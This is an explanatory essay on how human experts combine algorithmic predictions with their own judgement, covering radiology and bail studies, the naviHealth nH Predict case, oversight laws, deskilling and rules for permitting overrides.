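In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own knowledge. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that estimates the chance of various medical conditions from a chest X-ray. The radiologists read the X-rays of past patients at Stanford in four setups: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The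 history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These last two groups let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

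Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists. Their main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If we pick one patient with a condition and one without it at random, the AI gives the patient with the condition the higher score about 85% of the time. Combining the AI's estimates perfectly with a radiologist's would raise this to 88%.

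When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%. This suggests that they could use private information but had trouble using the AI.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a condition was absent. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

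### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Someone who used evidence correctly wouldn't do worse on average with an extra piece of it, since she could always ignore it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists changed their minds:

log odds with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log odds without the AI.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI makes such a prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. A radiologist who weighed everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would calculate the ratio taking into account what she had already seen. The best-fitting model had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. With that b, a prediction that should double the odds raises them by only about 20%.

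The researchers call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also reports it. Automation neglect alone wouldn't have made the radiologists less accurate than they were without the AI, because an adjustment in the right direction helps even if it is too small.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's score as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a kind of shadow that the AI usually scores at 50%. This time the AI gives it 30%. That is lower than usual for such a shadow, so she should worry less. But if she treats the score as separate evidence, she will worry more, because 30% is well above the 10% rate for patients in general.

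The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI's estimate of the chance of a condition was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. In about 23% of readings, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and in those readings the AI did make them less accurate.

Automation neglect leads people to override confident predictions that they should accept. Ignoring the overlap can lead them to treat a doubtful prediction as confirmation of what they already suspected.

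Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case of suspected cloudy lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases alone. Radiologists should take part in at most about 51% of cases, however much a miss costs, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly and a miss cost $10,000, they should decide about 79% of cases with the AI's help. Full discretion was therefore rarely best for these radiologists, although it would have suited better-trained ones.

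### People who know how good they are

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, looked for the traits that help people use an AI well. They showed 732 people online 160 photographs and asked them to estimate the chance that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. These participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

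The researchers measured each participant's ability and calibration from their answers to the other photographs. Ability was the share of photographs the participant got right, and calibration was how close their average confidence came to that share. About 80% of participants were overconfident when they worked alone.

The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Yet 68% of the people who had its help did worse than if they had copied it every time. Each of them saw only 80 photographs with the AI, so some must have done worse by chance. More confident participants lost more when the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, and less confident ones lost more when it was wrong.

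The regression that Caplin and colleagues report implies the following results for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

| Ability and calibration | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, poor calibration | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 |
| Low ability, good calibration | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| High ability, poor calibration | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.6 |
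| High ability, good calibration | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 |

When they work alone, the able but poorly calibrated person performs much better than the less able person who knows her limits, but with the AI they perform almost equally well. A court or hospital that gave discretion to the people who performed best before the algorithm arrived would therefore give it to some who waste much of the algorithm's advice.

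People who gain the most from an AI's advice should not necessarily be free to override it. Less able people with good calibration gain a lot because they know when to defer, and a mandate would make them defer every time. The case for discretion depends on a person's gain g over the AI alone, which was negative for most participants. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the version published in *Management Science*, keeps the main conclusions about ability and calibration.

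In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) checked whether the pattern found when people guessed ages from photographs also held in medicine, using data from the 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Across the 15 kinds of finding analyzed, the AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.49 percentage points more from it (standard error 0.22), which is nearly as large as the average gain.

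This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the photographs, because Martin didn't assign calibration at random and the result depends on how he measured it. Average confidence can match average accuracy by accident. If someone is right about 60% of the cases she is 90% sure of, and 90% of the cases she is 60% sure of, she gets a perfect calibration score when there are equal numbers of each, even though she would override the algorithm in the wrong cases. When Martin used a stricter measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at ten levels of confidence, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

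If calibration does matter, training people to be better calibrated may be an alternative to restricting them. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. They also estimate that the AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

### Testing for private information

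An authority may want to know whether its experts have any private information before it decides how much freedom to give them. Alur and colleagues devised a test for this and applied it to medical triage. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) explains how the test works and adapts it to college advising.

The researcher pairs cases that look the same in the algorithm's data. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor predicts that one will have a bleed and the other won't. If she knows nothing beyond the records, swapping her two predictions should make them no less accurate on average. The researcher tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the predictions, calculates the total error, and repeats this many times. If only two of 99 shuffled versions have a smaller error than the real predictions, the p-value is 3/100, which is good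 evidence that the doctor used information outside the records.

The doctor who notices strong and weak warning signs would easily pass this test. The algorithm is wrong in 42.5% of the cases she overrides and only about 8% of the rest, so swapping decisions between similar patients would make her decisions worse. But her overrides reduce accuracy. Passing the test is a good reason to collect an expert's knowledge, perhaps as an extra input to the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the expert should make the final decision.

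Schechtman and colleagues studied a trial at Georgia State University that assigned 520 new students in 2016 to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. The trained advisers used an early-warning system that predicted academic risk, reviewed each student's degree plan regularly, and chose how to help. Their students had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years and a graduation rate 7% higher after six. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions in the wider trial to see significant benefits.

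The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show whether the advisers' discretion helped. The early-warning system predicted which students were at risk, and the advisers chose what to do about it. The trial had no comparison group of advisers who had to follow an algorithm's choice of action.

The researchers looked for indirect evidence in the trained advisers' logs, which covered 3,507 meetings with 424 students after they had removed incomplete records. They paired students with similar records and checked whether each kind of action by an adviser predicted how the student fared that term. Five of the 20 kinds did, including helping a student to develop a degree plan. Because these five made up 67% of the advisers' actions, the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the interventions were "potentially expertly targeted".

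That estimate is generous because it counts every use of the five actions, whether or not the action suited the student. Three of the five, such as telling students to correct their schedules, predicted worse results. The advisers may have spotted students who were already in trouble, or their advice may have done harm. Recommending a schedule predicted that a student would return the next term, but students who plan to return are also more likely to ask for a schedule. The researchers prove that data of this kind can't distinguish between such explanations without further assumptions.

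The pairing also relied on what the university knew about students when they enrolled. So an adviser who reacted to last term's bad grades would seem to have private information, even though an algorithm could have used those grades too.

The advisers' written notes are better evidence that they knew things the records left out. In an example based on a real case, a student's medical condition made it hard to walk long distances, so the adviser worked out a schedule with classrooms close together. This is much like Meehl's broken-leg case, except that the adviser used the information to choose a remedy, not to correct a forecast.

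### When the algorithm improves

CheXpert was seven years old when Agarwal and colleagues wrote the 2026 version of their study, so the share of radiologists it outperformed is a poor guide to how many could improve on a current system. Radiologists may make the same mistakes in combining evidence when they use newer software, but a better AI changes which overrides are worth making.

Suppose a new version of the algorithm in the opening example makes a third as many errors in every kind of case. It would then be wrong in only about 13 of the 50 cases with the strong warning sign. If the doctor keeps overriding it in those 50 cases, she corrects 13 errors and adds 37. The overrides that used to help most would now do harm, and she might not notice the change.

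The result is different if the algorithm made those errors because it never received a particular fact, such as something the patient tells the doctor. Better training on the same data wouldn't supply the fact, so the algorithm might still be wrong in 40 of the 50 cases. The clinical history gave the radiologists this kind of information. A system that could read the history along with the X-ray might remove much of their advantage, even if it was no better at reading images.

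Radiologists change their habits as they use a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged cases and others accepting nearly all.

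Fewer overrides could mean the radiologists learned to trust software that was usually right, or that they stopped checking it carefully. Out of every 100 flagged scans, they now accept about 18 they would once have rejected. Whether patients are better off depends on how many of those 18 patients have an embolism, and on how much harm the treatment does to the others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in mortality, but a change in so few diagnoses might not show up in death rates even if it helped or harmed patients.

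None of these studies tested the same people with both an older and a newer system, so they can't show whether the share of people who can improve on an algorithm has shrunk. A hospital could check this for its own staff by counting right and wrong overrides again after each major update. It could then withdraw permission for the kinds of override that no longer help.

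## How compliance is enforced and what it does to skill

A hospital can reduce overrides without forbidding them by making them unpleasant for staff, for example by counting them in performance reviews. If the pressure is strong enough, people will behave much as they would under a mandate. The best-documented case comes from American health insurance.

### A 1% target

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers pay for nursing home care after a hospital stay, but only while the patient needs daily skilled care. naviHealth, a company that manages these stays, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each will last. The tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health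 insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that internal naviHealth documents set a target for case managers, the nurses and therapists who follow each patient. In 2022 case managers had to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the number naviHealth's tool predicted. In 2023 the margin fell to less than 1%, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their actual total had to be within one day of that. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the series.

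This resembles Frankel's rule for hiring managers, because it limits an average, not each individual case. But the margin is so small that if one of the ten patients catches pneumonia and needs ten more days, the other nine must shorten their stays by a total of nine days.

A case manager could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose she handles 400 stays a year and the tool predicts an average of 17 days. Its predictions are right on average, but patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. If she lets everyone stay as long as they need, her yearly average has a standard error of 0.4 days, while the 1% target allows only 0.17 days. About a third of such case managers would miss the 1% target by chance, compared with a tenth for the 3% target. (The figures are invented.)

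Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined for missing the target even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. According to the training material, when a nurse objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers should point to the tool's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Meehl thought clinicians should have to answer that question too, but he wanted someone to count how often their answers were right.

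UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool, or encourages employees to use it, to deny care. A spokesperson said that the 1% target relied on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and didn't apply to any individual patient's care. If so, luck would largely average out across cases, and a single case manager would have little to fear. But the target appeared in a document setting out one case manager's 2023 goals, and a presentation showed a group of case managers' monthly results against it. That supports the former employees' account, though it doesn't show how managers treated case managers who missed the target.

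The company's lawyers gave a fuller reply in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). They wrote that care coordinators may approve a stay but only physicians can deny one, and that physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The lawyers added that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's case, but make the final choice of date themselves.

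Both accounts could be true. Physicians decide the cases that coordinators refer, so pressure on coordinators can affect who loses coverage and when, even if physicians make every denial without looking at the prediction. Some former employees also said that the physicians deferred to the tool.

### What the lawsuit has established

The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the tool had a "90% error rate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. The figure is the share of challenged denials that patients won on appeal, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an overview by a critic of the insurers. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, out of 10,000 patients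 who lost coverage, 20 appealed and 18 won. We know almost nothing about the other 9,980, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than most. Even when a successful appeal shows that a denial was wrong, it doesn't show that the tool caused the denial.

In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims proceed, both of which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

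*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records could show whether the target worked as a mandate. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. But the order does not decide whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

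By early September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action. Its *Minute Entry* (2026) of September 1 gives the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence, and the two sides were to propose new dates for other steps. In the earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had set a December 31, 2026 deadline for requesting class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

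### Pressure without a target

Recommendations can change decisions even when nobody sets a target. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. For example, if judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without the recommendations, they would have been lenient in 65 to 70 with them.

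Albright thinks the recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for certain decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice to release him can point to that advice, while a judge who ignored advice to detain him has to defend the decision alone. The same pressure may explain why the mid-Atlantic judges' release rate dropped at the score where the advice changed, although defendants just above and below that score were almost equally risky. Neither result shows whether the changed decisions were better or worse.

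McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what such pressure does to decisions. Let c₁ be the harm of jailing a harmless defendant and c₂ the harm of releasing one who misbehaves. Let Δ be the extra cost to the judge if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he misbehaves. When the algorithm recommends detention, she releases the defendant only if she thinks his chance of misbehaving is no higher than

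c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If c₁ and c₂ are both 1 and Δ is zero, she releases anyone whose chance of misbehaving is at most 50%. If Δ is 2, perhaps because she fears bad press, her limit falls to 25%. She will then jail a man with a 30% chance of misbehaving, even though she knows that releasing him would be better for society.

In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each see only one of two numbers. Each number is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if they add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention if its own number is above 0.5. The table gives the results when wrongful detention and wrongful release do equal harm and the judge faces the same extra penalty for wrongly overriding either recommendation.

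| What the judge faces | Recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | – | 25.0% |
| A recommendation, with no extra cost | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| A recommendation, with an extra cost of 2 | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| A recommendation, with an overwhelming extra cost | 0% | 25.0% |

The recommendation halves the judge's errors if she can use it freely. As the extra penalty grows, she uses less of what she knows, until she decides as she would under a mandate. In this example, she then does no better than she did without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that she can do worse in other settings.

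One proposal is for the algorithm to make the recommendation that judges fear defying less often, or to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. A judge who gets no recommendation in a borderline case can use her private information fully because she has nothing to defy.

The model assumes that the decision-maker interprets her information correctly. But most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a little fear of overriding might have improved their decisions.

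In the model, the judge is penalized only for overrides that turn out to be wrong, so she still overrides when she is certain. The former naviHealth employees described a harsher system, in which extra days counted against them even when the patient needed the time. Suppose a wrong decision does harm of 1 and every override, right or wrong, carries a penalty of 1.5. The decision-maker will then follow the algorithm even when she knows it is wrong, so the penalty prevents good overrides as well as bad ones.

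### What the law requires of the human

Several laws require a human to take part in decisions like these. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

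An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that makes the final lending decision "draws strongly" on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. An employer that forbade every override probably could not provide this kind of oversight. But the duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules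 for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The bill also bars an insurer's AI tool from basing its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. In 2026 the state banned employers from firing people on the decision of an AI alone.

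Medicare Advantage plans are subject mainly to federal rules. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about physical therapy in nursing homes, a federal judge had already ruled that patients have a right to an individual assessment and that blanket rules can't replace it.

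These laws prohibit full automation of many decisions, and some would probably also prohibit a mandate to follow the algorithm. They are less effective against informal pressure to follow it. A physician who approves nearly everything the software suggests may be exercising her judgement, protecting her job or short of time, and an inspector who looks only at her signature can't tell which.

### Whether the human can do what the law expects

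Laws of this kind also rely on the person to spot the algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart. Much of the evidence from judges and radiologists supports this argument.

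Green thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because it believes its staff will catch the errors, and when they don't, they are blamed instead of the officials who chose the algorithm. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

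One reply is that people sometimes do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about the family, which may be why. Green could accept this result, since it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce, but it shows that oversight can work.

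Another reply is that human involvement serves purposes besides accuracy. A person facing eviction or dismissal may reasonably want someone to listen to them, give reasons and take responsibility for the decision. But a human who has no real power to change the outcome can't do much of this either.

How well oversight works also depends on who does it. In 2020 Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare patient, broke her leg, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. An algorithm predicted that she would need 15 days in a nursing home, and the insurer stopped paying a few days after that. She lost appeals to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer before a judge ruled that the insurer must pay for the whole stay of nearly three months. Humans had reviewed the decision at every stage, and a law requiring only one human review would have left her with a bill of almost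 $40,000.

### What happens to skill

A rule about using an algorithm may also change skill, which the argument so far has treated as fixed. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI once they had grown used to working with it. The centres had introduced the AI in late 2021.

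In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so we can't infer the effect on trainees from these results.

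The researchers think that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed as well. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. If nothing else had changed, either the AI made detection worse or the doctors' own skill fell so steeply that the AI couldn't make up for it. It seems more likely that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and a lapse in attention might be easy to reverse.

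These doctors were free to ignore the AI, so the study doesn't test a mandate. A mandate might damage skill more, because doctors who can't act on their own judgement have little reason to form one. It might damage skill less if they kept practising on cases the algorithm didn't cover.

Any loss of skill would matter most for overrides, which depend on seeing something that the algorithm missed. If the doctor in the previous section's first example got out of practice and began to miss half of the strong warning signs, her best overrides would produce only half the gain. A hospital that imposed a mandate and tested its staff a few years later might find that few could beat the algorithm, and conclude that the mandate had been right from the start. New doctors who had always worked under the mandate might never have learned to recognise the signs.

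A mandate also removes the data an authority needs to find the algorithm's mistakes. If every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had followed the recommendations, Angelova and colleagues would have had no differences between judges to compare, and nobody could have discovered that some did better than the algorithm.

Strict compliance could make nH Predict look more accurate than it is. If case managers get patients out on the predicted day, the predictions will look correct in the records. If those records are added to the database, the tool's later predictions will be based partly on stays it helped to shorten. The length of a stay also depends on things like whether the patient can afford to remain, as the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer told STAT.

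An authority can keep some of this information by asking decision-makers to record their own decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation, even if they must then follow it. This would keep them in practice and show the authority where they disagree with the algorithm. In nursing homes, the authority could check whether the patients whom a case manager wanted to keep were more likely to return to hospital. It would learn less about bail decisions, because the selective labels problem would remain.

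## Oversight rules that vary with the person or the case

Allowing some overrides of the algorithm but not others is better than both a mandate and full discretion only if the authority can tell in advance which overrides are likely to be good. It can try to choose which people may override or in which cases overrides are allowed, and each approach requires different knowledge.

| Design | What the authority has to know |
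|---|---|
| Only some people may override | How well each person overrides |
| Skilled people get more of the cases | The same, and whether they stay as good with a heavier load |
| Everyone learns to use the facts that skilled people use | What the skilled do differently, and whether others can learn it |
| Overrides only for listed reasons | Which facts predict the outcome but don't appear in the algorithm's data |
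| A second person must approve each override | Whether reviewers can tell good overrides from bad ones |
| The algorithm decides some cases and people decide the rest | How often people are right in each kind of case |
| People get advice only in some cases | Which mistakes they make alone, and when they will listen |

### Earning the right to override

In the first ten-judge court, nine judges each add 3 points of misconduct to the algorithm's rate and one removes 3. Exempting the good judge from a mandate would save 0.3 points. Suppose the court chooses whom to exempt with a test that passes the skilled judge 80% of the time and each unskilled judge 10% of the time. Compared with a mandate for everyone, misconduct changes by

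(9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.8 × 3) / 10 = +0.03 points.

The court would do slightly better to exempt nobody. On average, 0.8 skilled judges and 0.9 unskilled ones pass the test, so more than half of those allowed to override the algorithm shouldn't be. Exempting the judges who pass would do at least as well as exempting nobody only if each unskilled judge had at most about an 8.9% chance of passing.

In the second court, where four judges add 2 points to misconduct and six remove 2, the same test leaves misconduct 0.88 points lower than under a mandate and 0.48 points lower than under full discretion. Even if all four weak judges passed, misconduct would still be lower than under a mandate, but letting everyone override would then reduce it further.

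Let s be the share of judges who are skilled, G the average benefit of freeing a skilled one and L the average harm of freeing an unskilled one. If a share h of the skilled and f of the unskilled pass the test, selective discretion beats a mandate when

f / h < s × G / ((1 − s) × L).

The right-hand side is 1/9 in the first court and 1.5 in the second. The test has to be better when skilled people are rarer, and the mid-Atlantic judges look much more like the first court.

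Caseloads limit how accurate the test can be. With 500 released defendants, a judge's misconduct rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the first court exempts any judge whose misconduct rate is below the algorithm's expected rate, the skilled judge passes 97% of the time and each unskilled judge 3% of the time. Misconduct is then 0.21 points lower than under a mandate, out of a possible 0.3. With 125 defendants, the standard error doubles, the pass rates become 83% and 17%, and misconduct is 0.22 points higher than under a mandate.

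A court with small caseloads can set a higher standard. If judges have to beat the algorithm by 3 points on their record, the skilled judge passes half the time, but each unskilled judge passes only 3% of the time, and the court gains 0.07 points. Real judges don't fall into two groups, which makes errors more common but less harmful, because a test most often misclassifies judges who are about as good as the algorithm.

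Judges can't build a record of overrides under a mandate to follow the algorithm. The court could ask them to write down what they would have done, but it could check their answers only when a judge would have jailed someone the algorithm released, because the defendant's behaviour after release shows whether she was right. The court can't observe how a defendant the algorithm jailed would have behaved if released. A judge could therefore earn the right to be stricter than the algorithm but not more lenient, unless the court let her release some defendants the algorithm would jail as an experiment.

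People may also change their behaviour to pass the test. A judge could jail more people to improve her figures, unless the court compares her with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she can swap shifts, she can avoid the kinds of defendant she finds hard to judge.

Even an honest doctor may override an algorithm too rarely if she is judged by the wrong measure. Suppose a hospital withdraws permission to override from anyone whose overrides are right less than 70% of the time. A doctor makes 50 overrides, 40 of them right, for a net gain of 30 correct decisions. She could make another 100 that are right 60% of the time and gain 20 more, but her success rate would fall to 67% and she would lose her permission. If all errors are equally harmful, the hospital should judge doctors by the number of errors they correct minus the number they add.

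Permission to override the algorithm also needs an expiry date, because both people and algorithms get better or worse over time. But a court that counts only last year's cases to keep up with these changes has a smaller sample and may exempt the wrong judges.

### More cases for the skilled, or more skill for everyone

A court that has found its skilled judge can give her more cases. If she hears 20% of them and everyone else follows the algorithm, the saving doubles to 0.6 points, as long as having less time per case doesn't make her decisions worse. Alternatively, her colleagues could send her only the cases where they want to depart from the recommendation. If they wanted to do so in 18% of cases, as the mid-Atlantic judges did, they would send her about 16% of the court's cases on top of her own 10%.

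Once a skilled judge hears mostly disputed cases referred to her, her results are no longer comparable with those of other judges, and the court can't easily tell whether she is still good. To find out, it would have to keep assigning her some ordinary cases at random.

Training judges doesn't require the court to identify the less skilled ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as a defendant's finances when the judge sets cash bail. The less skilled judges set cash bail more often, and their results were worse among defendants who paid it and were released. These judges may have set amounts that some risky defendants could afford and some harmless ones could not.

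Angelova and colleagues also point to research on forecasting tournaments, where the best forecasters were better at separating signal from noise and interventions improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. If judges are similar, teaching them what to ignore may help more than giving them more to consider. But the bail study only compared judges, so it can't show that weak judges would improve by copying strong ones. The improvement would also have to be very large to make a mandate unnecessary. In the first ten-judge court, training would have to cut each weak judge's harm from 3 points to a third of a point before full discretion did as well as a mandate.

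### Listed reasons and second opinions

A hospital may know that some facts justify an override even if it doesn't know which of its doctors are skilled. It could allow overrides only for those facts, roughly as the pretrial agency in the mid-Atlantic city does. If the doctor who noticed a strong warning sign and a weak one could override only for the strong one, she would get 30 more of her 1,000 cases right than under a mandate.

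A list of permitted reasons to override the algorithm is most useful for facts that are too rare or too awkward for the algorithm to use. If a fact is common and easy to record, the designer may as well add it to the formula. But a list can't include situations nobody has anticipated, which are what people hope a human will notice. And if it includes something vague, like "the patient looks unwell", doctors can override whenever they want. One compromise is to allow a few unlisted overrides with a written reason, then add to the list the reasons that usually turn out to be right.

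Alternatively, the hospital could require a colleague to approve each override. The same doctor makes 200 overrides when she acts on both signs, 85 right and 115 wrong. If her colleague approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the hospital gains about 33 correct decisions compared with a mandate, slightly more than with the list. If the colleague instead approves 60% of the wrong ones, the gain disappears. A colleague who reads the same notes and trusts the same weak sign could easily be that lenient. The hospital doesn't need anyone's track record, but it needs a second doctor's time in a fifth of all cases.

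### Letting the algorithm decide the clear cases

An authority can also divide the cases between the algorithm and the humans, but their overall accuracy doesn't show which cases each should get. Suppose software is right in 85% of cases and a doctor in 80%. If she is right whenever the software is wrong, a perfect division would get every case right, but if she makes all of its mistakes and some of her own, no division can beat the software alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a general result that a rule using only the overall accuracy of the human and the AI generally can't do better than both.

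*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no rule for turning a clinician's and an algorithm's probabilities of disease into a decision is reliable in every setting, unless it in effect always follows the same one of them. Following whichever is more confident will therefore be unreliable in some settings. The theorem does allow arrangements in which one of them only picks out obvious cases, much as Meehl would have let a clinician override a statistical prediction because of an obvious fact such as a broken leg. Other arrangements can work too, but only if the designer knows more about how the clinician and the algorithm make mistakes.

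*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows what a designer needs to know to choose between a person and an AI when a question has two possible answers. Suppose the AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, and x is accurate on average. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The person should decide when V(x) is higher than the AI's probability of being right, and the AI should decide otherwise. The designer therefore needs to know V(x), but not why people make mistakes.

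The same curve shows whether to give people the AI's exact estimate. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 40% and another at 60%. The designer could reveal both figures or only their average, 50%. Revealing both gives an accuracy halfway between V(0.4) and V(0.6), while revealing only the average gives V(0.5). If the curve bends upwards, revealing both is better. The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a person sees, not on how the system arrived at it.

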